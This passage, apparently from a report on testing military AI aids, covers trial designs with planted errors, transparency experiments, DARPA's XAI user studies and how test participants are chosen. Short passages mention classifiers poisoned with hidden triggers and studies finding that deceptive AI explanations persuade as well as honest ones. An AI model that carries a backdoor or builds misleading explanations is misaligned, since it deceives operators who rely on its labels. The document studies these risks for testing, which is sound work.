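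A trial lasting hours or days can measure initial trust, the reaction to an early error and the decline in monitoring that can appear after about 20 minutes. It can't show whether operators check less after six months, or whether training still protects them by then. A short trial may also contain no errors for operators to react to. If a classifier is 99% accurate and an operator reviews 50 of its labels, there is about a 60% chance that all 50 will be right. Two identical trials could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about trust because an error occurred in only one of them.

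Planting errors solves that problem, but each one an operator discovers also teaches the operator to check. A tester who plants errors every month may keep operators alert and then report that complacency never developed. One solution is to randomly assign operators to groups that encounter their first planted error at different times.

| Time since first use | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
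| **First day** | One wrong label | All labels right | All labels right |
| **One month** | All labels right | One wrong label | All labels right |
| **Six months** | One wrong label | One wrong label | One wrong label |

Each test session would last two hours and use recorded footage with known correct labels. Operators would also have to answer the radio and do their other normal duties. The wrong label would come 40 minutes into the session, late enough for operators' checking to have declined and early enough to observe any recovery. If an operator accepted it, a correction would appear a minute later, so that every operator learned of the error. Operators would rate their trust before the session, just before the wrong label, and after 10, 20 and 40 further labels. The groups without an error would rate theirs at the same points. The system's log would record how long operators looked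 at each vehicle and when they asked for a second pass.

Comparing group A with the others on the first day would show how far trust falls after an error, how quickly it recovers and whether operators' checking changes with it. If operators grew complacent, the catch rate for the first planted error would fall from group A on the first day to group B at one month and group C at six months. If groups A and B caught more errors than group C at six months, their earlier exposure to errors would still be helping them. Testers should also add new operators at six months, using the same version of the software, because otherwise a change in the classifier could be mistaken for a change in the operators.

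This schedule works best for aids that rarely fail. Between sessions, the operators would use the classifier in their normal work and encounter its real errors. If it were 95% accurate and each operator reviewed 100 labels a day, each operator in group C would encounter about five errors a day and would have considerable experience of them by the sixth month. Testers should therefore record the errors that each operator is known to have noticed.

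The schedule also needs a lot of people. With one planted error per session, each operator contributes only a single catch or miss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 50%, a study would need about 40 operators per group. With ten per group, the same drop would mean eight catches against five, which could easily be chance. A smaller program could rely more on viewing times and requests for a second pass, which give many measurements per operator, and use the questions about what the operator saw to check whether operators still notice what they look at.

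Testers can't safely plant wrong labels in live missions, and operators who know they are being tested will probably check more than they do at work, so the catch rates are likely to be too high at every stage. The change over six months would still be informative if being tested affected operators about equally each time. A program with only a week can run the first-day comparison and plant one wrong label late in a long, monotonous session, but it should report that it has no evidence about operators who have used the classifier for longer.

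## Experiments on workload, situation awareness and interface design

Interface design, like training, can get operators to check an aid's output. Designers decide whether the aid shows information or recommends a decision, and how much of its reasoning it shows. In one simulator experiment, people accepted almost two-thirds fewer wrong recommendations when each recommendation came with a short reason.

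### Information or a recommendation

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) divides the work an aid can do into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Information aids automate the first two stages, and decision aids automate the last two. A drone display that shows each vehicle's speed and distance from a convoy is an information aid, while one that tells the operator which vehicle to report first is a decision aid. A single system can automate the stages to different degrees. THAAD, the US system for intercepting ballistic missiles, automates much of the first three but leaves people in control of carrying out the action.

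Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman compared an information aid with three decision aids in a 2007 experiment. Participants saw a map of a simulated battlefield with enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. They had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. The information aid listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, and left the choice to the participant. Of the decision aids, one ranked all the pairings, one gave the top three and one gave only the best. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

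When the aid was right, it improved accuracy, more so with the decision aids than with the information aid. The benefit grew as the aid narrowed the choice from a full ranking to a single pairing. Reliable decision aids also made people significantly faster. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three decision aids but not with the information aid. The harm was greater when the aid was 80% reliable than when it was 60% reliable, presumably because people had less reason to doubt it. Crocoll and Coury had found a similar difference between information and decision aids in 1990 with an air-defence task.

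People who saw the full ranking could still see every option, so missing options can't fully explain the harm. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that people with an information aid keep working out the value of each option themselves, while a decision aid does this for them. They recommend automating information to a very high level but keeping decision aids at a moderate level in high-risk work, unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

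Average accuracy alone wouldn't justify that advice. Suppose operators with an information aid choose correctly 80% of the time, while operators with a decision aid choose correctly 95% of the time when the aid is right and 50% when it is wrong. If the decision aid is right 80% of the time, its operators choose correctly 86% of the time overall, and they do better than the other group whenever the aid is right more than two-thirds of the time. A better reason for caution is that a decision aid leads different crews to make the same mistakes on the same targets, and an enemy who learns what fools the aid can cause those mistakes deliberately.

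In the 2025 drone experiment by Baker and colleagues, wrong AI cues misled most participants, and majority voting didn't correct their shared mistakes. The cues are hard to classify as either information or decisions, because they pointed people towards an answer without choosing an action for them. If they count as information, the result conflicts with the 2007 finding that wrong information did little harm. A classifier's label is similarly ambiguous. "Hostile" is an analysis of an image, but for an operator whose job is to report hostile vehicles, it is also the answer. Testers should therefore expect operators to treat labels much like recommendations.

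### The transparency model

If an aid does recommend decisions, its designers can disclose more about each one. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, set out a model of what to disclose. It concerns agents, meaning systems that sense their surroundings and act towards a goal. The model borrows the three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and projecting) and applies them to the operator's knowledge of the agent:

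- Level 1 is what the agent is doing: its current state, goals and proposed action. For example, it proposes sending drone 2 to the northern road.
- Level 2 is why: its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Drone 2 is the nearest one with an infrared camera.
- Level 3 is what it expects: the likely outcome and how uncertain it is. Drone 2 should arrive in four minutes, but fog may delay it.

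The levels don't have to build on one another. An operator with little time might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

Chen and colleagues aim for calibrated trust, so trust should fall if a display reveals that an agent is unreliable. They warn that extra information takes effort to read. Designers can reduce that effort by having the software calculate likely outcomes or combining several facts in one symbol, such as an icon whose size and opacity show a vehicle's time to target and capabilities.

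### What more disclosure did

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in an experiment published in 2016. Participants directed unmanned vehicles with help from an agent that offered two plans and recommended Plan A. They considered the commander's intent, intelligence messages and the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, then accepted Plan A or switched to Plan B. The simplest display showed only the basic plan. Another added the agent's reasons, and the fullest also showed uncertainties, such as how fog might affect a vehicle's speed.

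The first two columns of figures below come from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The last column is calculated from those rates using the earlier formula for team accuracy. An operator with those rates can improve on an aid only if the aid's accuracy is below the figure in that column.

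| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Operator helps if the aid's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan only** | 76% | 55% | 70% |
| **Plan and reasons** | 87% | 67% | 84% |
| **Plan, reasons and uncertainty** | 89% | 81% | 88% |

Both rates rose, so participants weren't simply becoming more trusting or more sceptical. Sensitivity (*d′*) rose from about 0.8 to 1.6 when the display showed reasons, and to 2.1 when it also showed uncertainty. Response times and workload ratings didn't differ between the displays. But operators with the best rates in the table would still reduce the accuracy of a 90% accurate aid to 88.2%.

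The experiment made wrong recommendations easier to catch than they might be in service. According to Bhaskara, the information supporting each recommendation was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so a careful reader could use it to reject the recommendation. In service, a classifier that mistakes a truck for a tank may also display a misleading reason. The accuracy of the supporting information could explain why the results conflict with those of the 2026 used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, in which people who saw a fuller display caught fewer of the aid's mistakes. In that experiment, the separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications could agree with each other and both be wrong.

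Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, compared the same three kinds of display in a simulated base-defence task, in which participants managed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles with an agent's help. When the agent disclosed more, participants performed better and calibrated their trust better, without reporting a significant increase in workload. Unlike Mercado's participants, they also took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. Stowers and colleagues consider the delay minor, but it might matter to a crew under missile attack.

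Operators may dislike some of the information that helps them. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, reported that showing uncertainty could reduce usability and trust, although Mercado's participants gave their highest trust ratings to recommendations that came with both reasons and uncertainty. A program that chose its display by surveying operators might remove the warnings about uncertainty, even though those warnings raised the rejection of wrong recommendations from 67% to 81% in Mercado's experiment.

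### When extra information backfires

People can also check an agent's advice less when it discloses more. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues had 60 people guide a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city. In each of three half-hour missions, an agent called RoboLeader recommended six route changes, two of them wrong. Participants also had to watch for hostile people, answer questions about the situation and follow messages from command, some of which contained the information they needed to reject RoboLeader's wrong advice.

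Wright's team randomly assigned 20 people to each of three displays. The first showed only the recommendation. The second added a reason, such as dense fog in the area. The third also showed the age of the report behind that reason, for example one, four or six hours.

| Display | Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 | People who accepted none |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation only** | 3.25 | 2 of 20 |
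| **With a reason** | 1.14 | 9 of 20 |
| **With a reason and the report's age** | 2.65 | 6 of 20 |

Giving reasons didn't make participants reject more correct recommendations, so the improvement wasn't just general suspicion. A stated reason probably gave them something specific to compare with the messages from command. Adding the report's age undid most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues think the age created ambiguity, because a six-hour-old report of fog may no longer be accurate, and that this ambiguity encouraged people to defer to RoboLeader.

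In a second experiment, the map also showed potential hazards on the alternative route. Reasons then had little effect on how often people accepted wrong recommendations, and results depended more on differences between participants. The benefit of reasons therefore depends on what else the operator can see, and a feature that worked on one display may not work on a program's own display.

Extra information can also reduce situation awareness. Selkowitz and colleagues had people monitor a robotic squad member, and paused the simulation to ask them about the robot. People who saw its predicted outcomes as well as its reasons understood its reasoning better than those who saw only its reasons, and were better at projecting what would happen. When the display also showed the robot's uncertainty, this advantage was no longer significant. Bhaskara concludes from five such studies that showing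 an agent's reasoning tends to improve performance, but further information doesn't reliably do so.

### Aids that add work

The Army laboratory built RoboLeader to reduce operators' work. The operator gives it a goal, and it plans routes and commands the other robots. Several experiments suggest that dealing with one such agent can lower perceived workload and improve situation awareness. But operators don't always spend the time it saves them on other tasks. In a 2010 experiment, people with RoboLeader finished missions sooner but were no better at detecting targets. In a 2013 experiment, giving it more autonomy sometimes made performance worse.

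Overall workload ratings can miss the work that an aid adds. In the convoy experiment, overall ratings on the NASA Task Load Index didn't differ significantly between displays. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload*, found that physiological measures were inconsistent with those ratings. Comparing the individual ratings with these measures indicated that the ambiguous information in the fullest display's extra line of text increased effort.

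The convoy simulation also could not show how reading the system's reasons takes attention away from other tasks. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge each recommendation, but the simulation then paused until they accepted or rejected it, so they could read the reasons without missing anything on the road. In service, a drone operator who spends five seconds reading the classifier's reasons is not watching the video during that time.

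### How many vehicles one operator can supervise

Reading time matters even more when one operator supervises several vehicles. A simple calculation gives an upper limit. If each drone flies alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one operator can serve

(60 + 20) ÷ 20 = 4 drones.

If a fuller display raises the attention time to 30 seconds, the limit drops to three.

The calculation assumes that the drones need attention one at a time. If each of four drones needs attention at random for a quarter of the time, two or more will need it at once about 26% of the time, and some will have to wait. An operator who is busy every second also has no time to notice anything unexpected, so a realistic limit is lower.

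Cummings and Guerlain (2007) looked for such a limit with 42 US Navy personnel, who monitored and redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16. They suggested that performance declines once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time. By that standard, the operator in the example could comfortably handle only two drones, since three would take up 75% of the time. A missile on a planned route needs far less attention than a drone whose video someone must watch, so the number of missiles one person can manage can't serve as a general ratio of vehicles to operators.

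The right staffing ratio also changes during a mission. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo propose adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between operator and machine as in the 1996 monitoring experiment, and they add mission events and the operator's physiology as possible triggers. They report that experiments with people supervising several robots on simulated reconnaissance missions supported using this approach to improve performance and situation awareness and to balance workload. Critics object that a system that changes its own role is harder to predict. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, also argue that planners must consider how human factors affect performance over time. A staffing ratio based on the first hour of a shift may therefore be too optimistic for later hours.

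### False alarms and misses

An aid that alerts operators to hostile vehicles can raise false alarms or miss real threats. False alarms make operators respond to alerts more slowly or ignore them. Misses make operators stop trusting that no alert means no threat, so they go back to searching the video themselves and have less attention for other work.

In two experiments published in 2006, Dixon and Wickens had people fly a simulated drone while searching for targets and monitoring its systems. When the aids were unreliable, false alarms were associated with worse handling of the system failures that the alerts were meant to signal, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks. A tester who measures only responses to alerts would therefore overlook much of the harm from misses.

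Developers can usually trade missed targets for false alarms, or the reverse, by changing how much evidence the classifier needs before it raises an alert. If ten of 1,000 vehicles are hostile, a sensitive setting might flag all ten plus 50 others, and the operator would spend ten minutes checking alerts at ten seconds each. A stricter setting might flag eight hostile vehicles and five others, which would take about two minutes to check. If the operator no longer trusts the classifier to flag every hostile vehicle and spends three seconds on each of the other 987, that adds about 49 minutes. If the operator doesn't check them, the two hostile vehicles among them go unreported.

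It isn't settled whether misses or false alarms do more harm overall. In Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than without it, but imperfect automation significantly reduced their performance. Automation prone to misses seemed slightly worse than automation prone to false alarms, though the difference was marginal. Which is worse for a drone team depends on how rare hostile vehicles are, how long each check takes and what else the operator has to do. Testers can find out by running the same missions at two alert settings and scoring the operator's other tasks as well as the response to alerts.

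### What simulators can establish

Simulators are the best place to test whether a design choice changes behaviour. Wright's team gave randomly assigned groups the same routes and the same wrong recommendations, and knew the right answer each time. The reasons shown on the display therefore very likely caused the drop in accepted errors from 3.25 to 1.14. Simulators can also repeat events that are too dangerous to stage in real life.

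The rates themselves are much less likely to carry over to military operations. People who accept a wrong route in a simulator put nobody in danger. Wright's participants trained for about an hour and a half and then worked for about two hours, which is too short to show whether people keep reading an agent's reasons after months of mostly good advice. RoboLeader was also wrong a third of the time, which may have kept participants more alert than an aid that fails once in a hundred recommendations would.

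A simulator also contains only the difficulties its designers thought to include, and they can leave out a lot. The National Academies give the example of an eye-disease system that worked under controlled conditions but not in clinics. Programs can reduce this problem by observing crews at work before building the scenarios, and by reproducing everything on the crew's real display.

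## User evaluations in DARPA's Explainable AI program

A deep learning classifier normally can't give an operator reasons for its output, because it turns an image into a label through a great many internal values that mean nothing to the operator. From 2017 to 2021, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program to develop systems that could explain their behavior. It required the developers to test the explanations on people. Users generally preferred systems that gave explanations, but the evidence that explanations help people reject wrong advice is much weaker.

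### What DARPA asked for

Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, define an explainable system as one that can give its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in the future. DARPA was concerned that the most accurate learning methods tended to be the hardest to explain. It chose eleven teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, to study the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

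The teams worked in two areas, data analytics and autonomy. In data analytics, which includes the drone classifier, a system picked out items of interest in large collections of images, video and text, and an analyst decided which to pursue and which were false alarms. In autonomy, a system learned to carry out simulated missions, such as flying a drone, and an operator decided which future tasks to give it. The plan was for the operator to see the system's explanation in a review after the mission, so the test would not have shown whether operators can use explanations during a flight.

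Gunning (2016) told bidders in a briefing, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, to describe how they would measure both the system's performance and the effectiveness of its explanations. Gunning and Aha held that only experiments with people could show whether an explanation worked, though they acknowledge that an automatic score would have been convenient.

The evaluation plan had four conditions: people used the new system with all of its explanations, with some of them, and with none, and they used the best available system that couldn't explain itself. The last condition matters because a developer may give up some accuracy to make a model explainable. Suppose operators label 84% of vehicles correctly with a new classifier when its explanations are hidden, 88% when they are visible, and 90% with an ordinary classifier. The explanations add four percentage points, but the operators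 would still do better with the ordinary classifier.

### The evaluation framework

The psychology team wrote the guide to measurement, *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). They proposed that a good explanation satisfies the user and improves the user's mental model, meaning their understanding of how the system works. A better mental model then leads to appropriate trust and better performance. The team treated this chain of effects as a hypothesis, so each step needed its own measure.

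| Measure | How to collect it | Example with the drone classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation goodness** | Independent judges complete a checklist | Is the reason for "hostile" clear and precise? |
| **User satisfaction** | Users rate the explanations after working with the system | Does the reason give enough detail? |
| **Mental model** | Users predict outputs, find faults in an explanation or draw a diagram | What label will a truck under trees get? |
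| **Task performance** | Testers score speed and accuracy | How many final labels are right? |
| **Appropriate trust** | Testers collect repeated ratings and compare reliance with the system's correctness | Does the operator accept right labels and reject wrong ones? |

Hoffman and colleagues also suggested asking users why they wanted an explanation, for instance because the system had surprised them. They warned that an explanation can suppress curiosity by overwhelming people with detail, which may leave a wrong mental model uncorrected.

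Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure. To test their satisfaction questionnaire, Hoffman and colleagues had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but only marginally significant with so few people. The bad explanations were sparse and included irrelevant details and some incorrect statements. The questionnaire can probably identify a poor explanation, but this check doesn't show that it can distinguish a true explanation from a well-written false one.

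Mental models are harder to measure because different methods can give conflicting results. Hoffman and colleagues cite a simulated industrial task in which people performed well with a limited or incorrect understanding of the process. They recommend using more than one method, and asking people who predict an output to say how confident they are and why.

The framework has no pass marks. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish a measure from its threshold, which they say comes from policy. For example, a surgeon with a 90% success rate might be in trouble in carpal tunnel surgery but would be exceptional in spinal surgery.

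### How three teams tested their explanations

The task in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020) came closest to the drone operator's job. In it, 160 online workers answered 20 questions about videos as if they were judging a cooking competition. One group had only the videos. A second group also saw an AI system's answers, 16 of which were right. A third saw those answers with the system's real explanations, which highlighted the relevant parts of the video and listed what the system had detected there. The fourth saw the same answers with explanations taken from other questions. Everyone learned the correct answer after each question.

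People with the real explanations made fewer errors and worked faster than people who saw only the answers. The answers alone gave no significant improvement over having no AI. People with the mismatched explanations were less accurate than people with no explanation. They also agreed with the system less often, so Nourani and colleagues concluded that they were under-relying on it.

With the real explanations, agreement with the system rose along with accuracy. Nourani and colleagues think people got better at spotting the system's errors, but people may instead have accepted more of its right answers.

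After the main task, the participants who had seen the system's answers tried to predict its answers to 20 new questions. Those who had also seen explanations were no better at this. Explanations had improved their performance on the main task without measurably improving their mental model, which is a problem for the proposed chain from explanation to mental model to performance. The session was short, and Nourani and colleagues suspect that people saw too few of the system's errors to learn how it tends to behave.

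Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, studied prediction more directly. Their 90 participants saw a photograph and a question about it, and predicted whether the team's AI system would answer correctly. On some trials, five of the groups also saw explanations, such as a map of the image areas the system gave most weight or a written description of relevant objects. These groups predicted more accurately overall than the control group, but when the team analyzed the system's right and wrong answers separately, the improvement was significant only for the wrong ones.

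It is valuable for an explanation to warn people about likely errors, but some of these explanations used descriptions that people had previously written for the same photographs, which a drone filming a new road would not have. The significance test also appears to treat more than 10,000 predictions from only 90 people as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty. Alipour and colleagues call this prediction "user-machine task performance", but participants never had to decide whether to use an answer.

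For the autonomy area, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, studied 124 people without AI training in a laboratory at Oregon State University. Participants watched an AI agent in a simple strategy game choose which object to attack. One group saw heat maps of what influenced the agent most. Another saw bars showing the points the agent expected from each option, divided into types such as damage to enemy forts. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither. Before each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice, and at the end they described how it made decisions.

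Only the group with both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the control group did. Prediction accuracy, however, varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time. On three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and the control group predicted best. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, every group did worse than guessing.

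The fuller display, which gave both explanations, also slowed people down. At every decision, it added more time than the sum of what each explanation added alone. People who used it accounted for 17 of the 27 times that someone ran out of time. Participants had at least eight minutes per decision, far longer than the eight seconds a drone operator might have.

Explanations did help some participants find a fault in the agent, which had learned to overestimate the penalty for harming its own side. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars. An explanation that is too slow for an operator could therefore still be useful to a developmental tester.

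| Study | Participants | What improved | What did not reliably improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nourani and colleagues** | 160 online workers | Accuracy and speed, if the explanations were accurate | Predicting the system's answers |
| **Alipour and colleagues** | 90 people | Predicting when the system would be wrong | Predicting when it would be right |
| **Anderson and colleagues** | 124 people in a laboratory | Describing how the agent decided | Predicting its next choice |

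Predicting or describing a system is a proxy task, a stand-in for the work the system is meant to support. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) cites a 2020 paper in which Buçinca and colleagues warned that proxy tasks and subjective ratings can be misleading in evaluations of explainable AI. None of the three studies separately reported how often people accepted correct advice and how often they rejected incorrect advice.

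### Results across the program

About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)* by Turek, who managed the program in its later years. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through a study, in person or by video call. The other 10,800, or 85%, took part unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. These figures don't show how many of the 10,800 were paid online workers, or how many of the 12,700 had military experience.

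DARPA originally planned to test all the systems on common problems in the second phase. In a retrospective written as the program ended in 2021, the program's managers and lead evaluator explain that they came to think it more valuable to explore many approaches across a range of problems. As a result, nobody can rank the teams' explanations by their results. The Naval Research Laboratory developed a system for scoring how well the user studies were designed, including their tasks, users, hypotheses and analysis, but it did not assess whether the explanations worked.

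Turek reports several general findings:

- Users preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions.
- Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for them to help.
- They were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting them could make performance worse.
- The measures could change over time.

The evaluation report that Turek cites dates from May 2019, after the first of three rounds, so these findings may not reflect everything the program learned. They are also summaries without effect sizes. The finding that explanations are "more helpful when the AI is wrong" is consistent with the prediction results of Alipour and colleagues, but it doesn't establish that operators would reject more wrong labels.

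Some of the program's successes were in helping users understand an algorithm, and others were in improving task performance. In a study by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, radiologists saw example images that explained how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. They evidently understood the algorithm, but they were better at predicting its answer than at identifying the condition, which is what matters for the patient. At Carnegie Mellon University, a person using an explanation tool was better than the automated systems of the time at detecting "poisoned" classifiers, which someone has tampered with so that a hidden trigger causes errors. This was an improvement in task performance, although the task is one for security testers rather than operators.

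The retrospective also reports that producing explanations can make a model more accurate. Turek's example is a method from the University of California, Berkeley, that checks whether a classifier is using the right part of an image. The method raised accuracy in identifying aircraft types from 87.5% to 88.9%. This gain doesn't require a user to read the explanation, so it shows an improvement in the model rather than in the human-machine team.

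### Do explanations reduce over-reliance?

Critics argue that explanations often make people accept more of an AI's advice, both good and bad. The best-known evidence is *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, which found that explanations did not increase the benefit people got from the AI. They did make people more likely to accept its recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

One reason may be that people take an explanation as a sign of competence. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites research in which merely having an explanation increased trust, whatever the explanation contained, and in which both AI experts and novices had unwarranted faith in numbers. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), 160 people judged a system that answered questions about pictures, and half of them also saw explanations it had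 generated. The explanations generally made the system seem more competent, regardless of how well it performed, although the researchers had expected them to reveal what it couldn't do.

The effect also depends on who the user is and what they see first. Nourani and colleagues cite an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues in which explanations helped people who were less familiar with the task but led to automation bias in those who knew it better. If that holds for imagery analysts, a program that tests its explanations on novices could draw the wrong conclusion about its experienced crews. According to the 2024 survey, people who saw a system's strengths early made significantly more errors later because of their good first impression.

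Defenders of explanations reply that these failures come from explanations that don't suit the task or the user. They point to evidence such as the convoy simulation, where a short reason cut acceptance of wrong routes by almost two-thirds. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) cites an experiment in which people judged logical arguments more accurately when the AI framed its explanation as a question than when it told them the cause. A question may work better because the user has to think before agreeing.

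The two sides are easier to reconcile if an explanation's value depends on whether the operator can quickly check it against other evidence. For example, if a classifier labels a truck "hostile" and highlights what it identifies as a gun on the roof, the operator can catch the error by looking and seeing a ladder. If the explanation is only that the truck's "movement pattern" is typical of hostile vehicles, the operator has nothing to check, and the explanation can only make the label more or less persuasive.

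This would also explain why bad explanations can cause either under-reliance or over-reliance. The mismatched explanations in the cooking study were visibly irrelevant, so people lost confidence even in right answers. An inaccurate explanation that fits a wrong answer well is likely to make people trust that answer. A tester who plants only absurd explanations would therefore miss the over-reliance.

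Explanations written by language models are especially likely to support a wrong answer, because a model can write a fluent case for almost any answer and its text need not describe how the answer was produced. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* also cites a study which found that deceptive AI systems that give explanations are as convincing as honest ones. Testers should therefore collect the explanations that the aid generates for its wrong answers, and compare operators who see them with operators who see the same answers alone. If the explanations raise acceptance of wrong answers as much as that of right ones, they are persuading operators without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

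More recent work hasn't settled the dispute. In the 2026 used-car experiment, people who were shown explanations caught fewer of the aid's mistakes, which gives the critics some support. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls for a shift away from the field's current approach altogether. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping explanations but adapting them to the operator's condition. Sensors would track signals such as brain activity, heart activity and eye movements, and the system would shorten its explanations when the operator was overloaded.

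That proposal addresses the delays that Anderson and colleagues found, but it is a concept without user data. When the AI performs badly and users start to doubt it, Fernando and colleagues suggest corrective, fallback or reassuring explanations to recover trust. This rule is risky because reassuring users whose doubt is justified would make over-reliance more likely.

### What the program left behind

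DARPA's program produced a public toolkit of software, papers and lessons, and its tools for poisoned classifiers contributed to work with TrojAI, a program run by the US intelligence community's research agency. The psychology team did not build a planned computational model that would predict how well an explanation would work, which the retrospective calls "a bridge too far". Developers therefore still have to test each explanation on people.

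By then, Turek was also considering decisions with no right answer, such as those where every option is harmful. He proposed giving an AI and a group of trusted human decision-makers the same scenarios, then measuring how closely the AI's responses matched the distribution of the humans' responses. This method could help test aids that recommend courses of action, but the result depends on which people are chosen, because it measures agreement with them.

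The program's influence on test guidance is harder to trace. The Pentagon's operational test office knew of the work, since its website has a page summarising the project (U.S. Department of Defense, *XAI*, 2022). CDAO's 2024 framework calls for tests of explanations, much as DARPA had asked of its bidders in 2016. But CDAO found no off-the-shelf measures for explanations, so the measures that Hoffman and colleagues published in 2018 had evidently not become standard in defence testing.

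Researchers don't routinely test explanations on people either. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from Georgia Tech, reported that very few earlier studies had included human participants and called for standard measures and experimental procedures. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which does research for the US military, reports that developers test very few explainable systems on the people who are supposed to understand them.

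## Who takes part in the tests, and how far results generalise

Many experiments on AI aids use people who will never operate one in the field. US law requires more suitable participants for operational tests. Section 4171 of Title 10, the part of the United States Code that governs the armed forces, bars a major weapon program from going beyond low-rate initial production (the first small batches) until it has completed operational testing. Section 139 of the same title defines this testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users".

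Computer modelling or simulation alone doesn't satisfy section 4171. In a major program, a company that helped develop the system can't help set the criteria for evaluating it, and the contractor's employees can help conduct the test only to the extent that the department plans for them to operate, maintain or support the system in combat. If a supplier's engineers will sit beside the drone operators in wartime to adjust the classifier, the test would be less realistic without them.

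A drone classifier may be too small a purchase to count as a major program. If so, the ban on contractor staff wouldn't apply, although the department's own instruction would still require an operational test. The legal definition doesn't specify how many users to test or what makes them typical. The National Academies describe operational testing as using "representative personnel", which leaves the same question open. An imagery unit may include a sergeant with twelve years' experience and a private who finished training last month, and they may use the classifier very differently.

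### Golden crews

CDAO's framework warns programs against testing with engineers, contractors or "golden" crews (hand-picked, unusually capable operators). An engineer who helped train the classifier knows that it fails on trucks under trees and will check those labels unprompted. A contractor's instructor may have seen thousands of the classifier's outputs, and works for a company that wants it to pass. A golden crew may be so good at recognising vehicles that it catches errors most operators would miss.

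Suppose experienced analysts catch 80% of wrong labels and new analysts catch 50%. A test with nine experienced analysts and one new one would give an average catch rate of 77%. In a unit with four experienced analysts and six new ones, the rate would be 62%. The unit would miss 38% of wrong labels instead of 23%, so the commander would receive about 65% more of them than the test predicted.

Expert crews can also make an aid look less useful than it is. They would have identified most of the vehicles correctly without it, so they gain little when its labels are right.

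### Testing the public

Most of the laboratory evidence on reliance comes from students, as in the life-support experiments, and online workers, as in the cooking-video experiments in DARPA's program. They are cheap and easy to recruit, but they usually learn the task in minutes or hours, have no commander or crew, and don't depend on the task for their careers.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a military task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten trials in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. On most trials they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice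 was right half the time, at random.

People with the least AI background (a combined measure of knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it) switched their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

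The low switching rate among people with the most AI background is the least certain part of the curve, because few participants had that much background. Only 25 of the 9,016 answered both questions about AI correctly. The switching rate also includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the advice more accurately.

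Horowitz and Kahn thought the public was a reasonable stand-in for the military because fairly junior personnel do this kind of identification, and they saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ.

### Cadets and serving personnel

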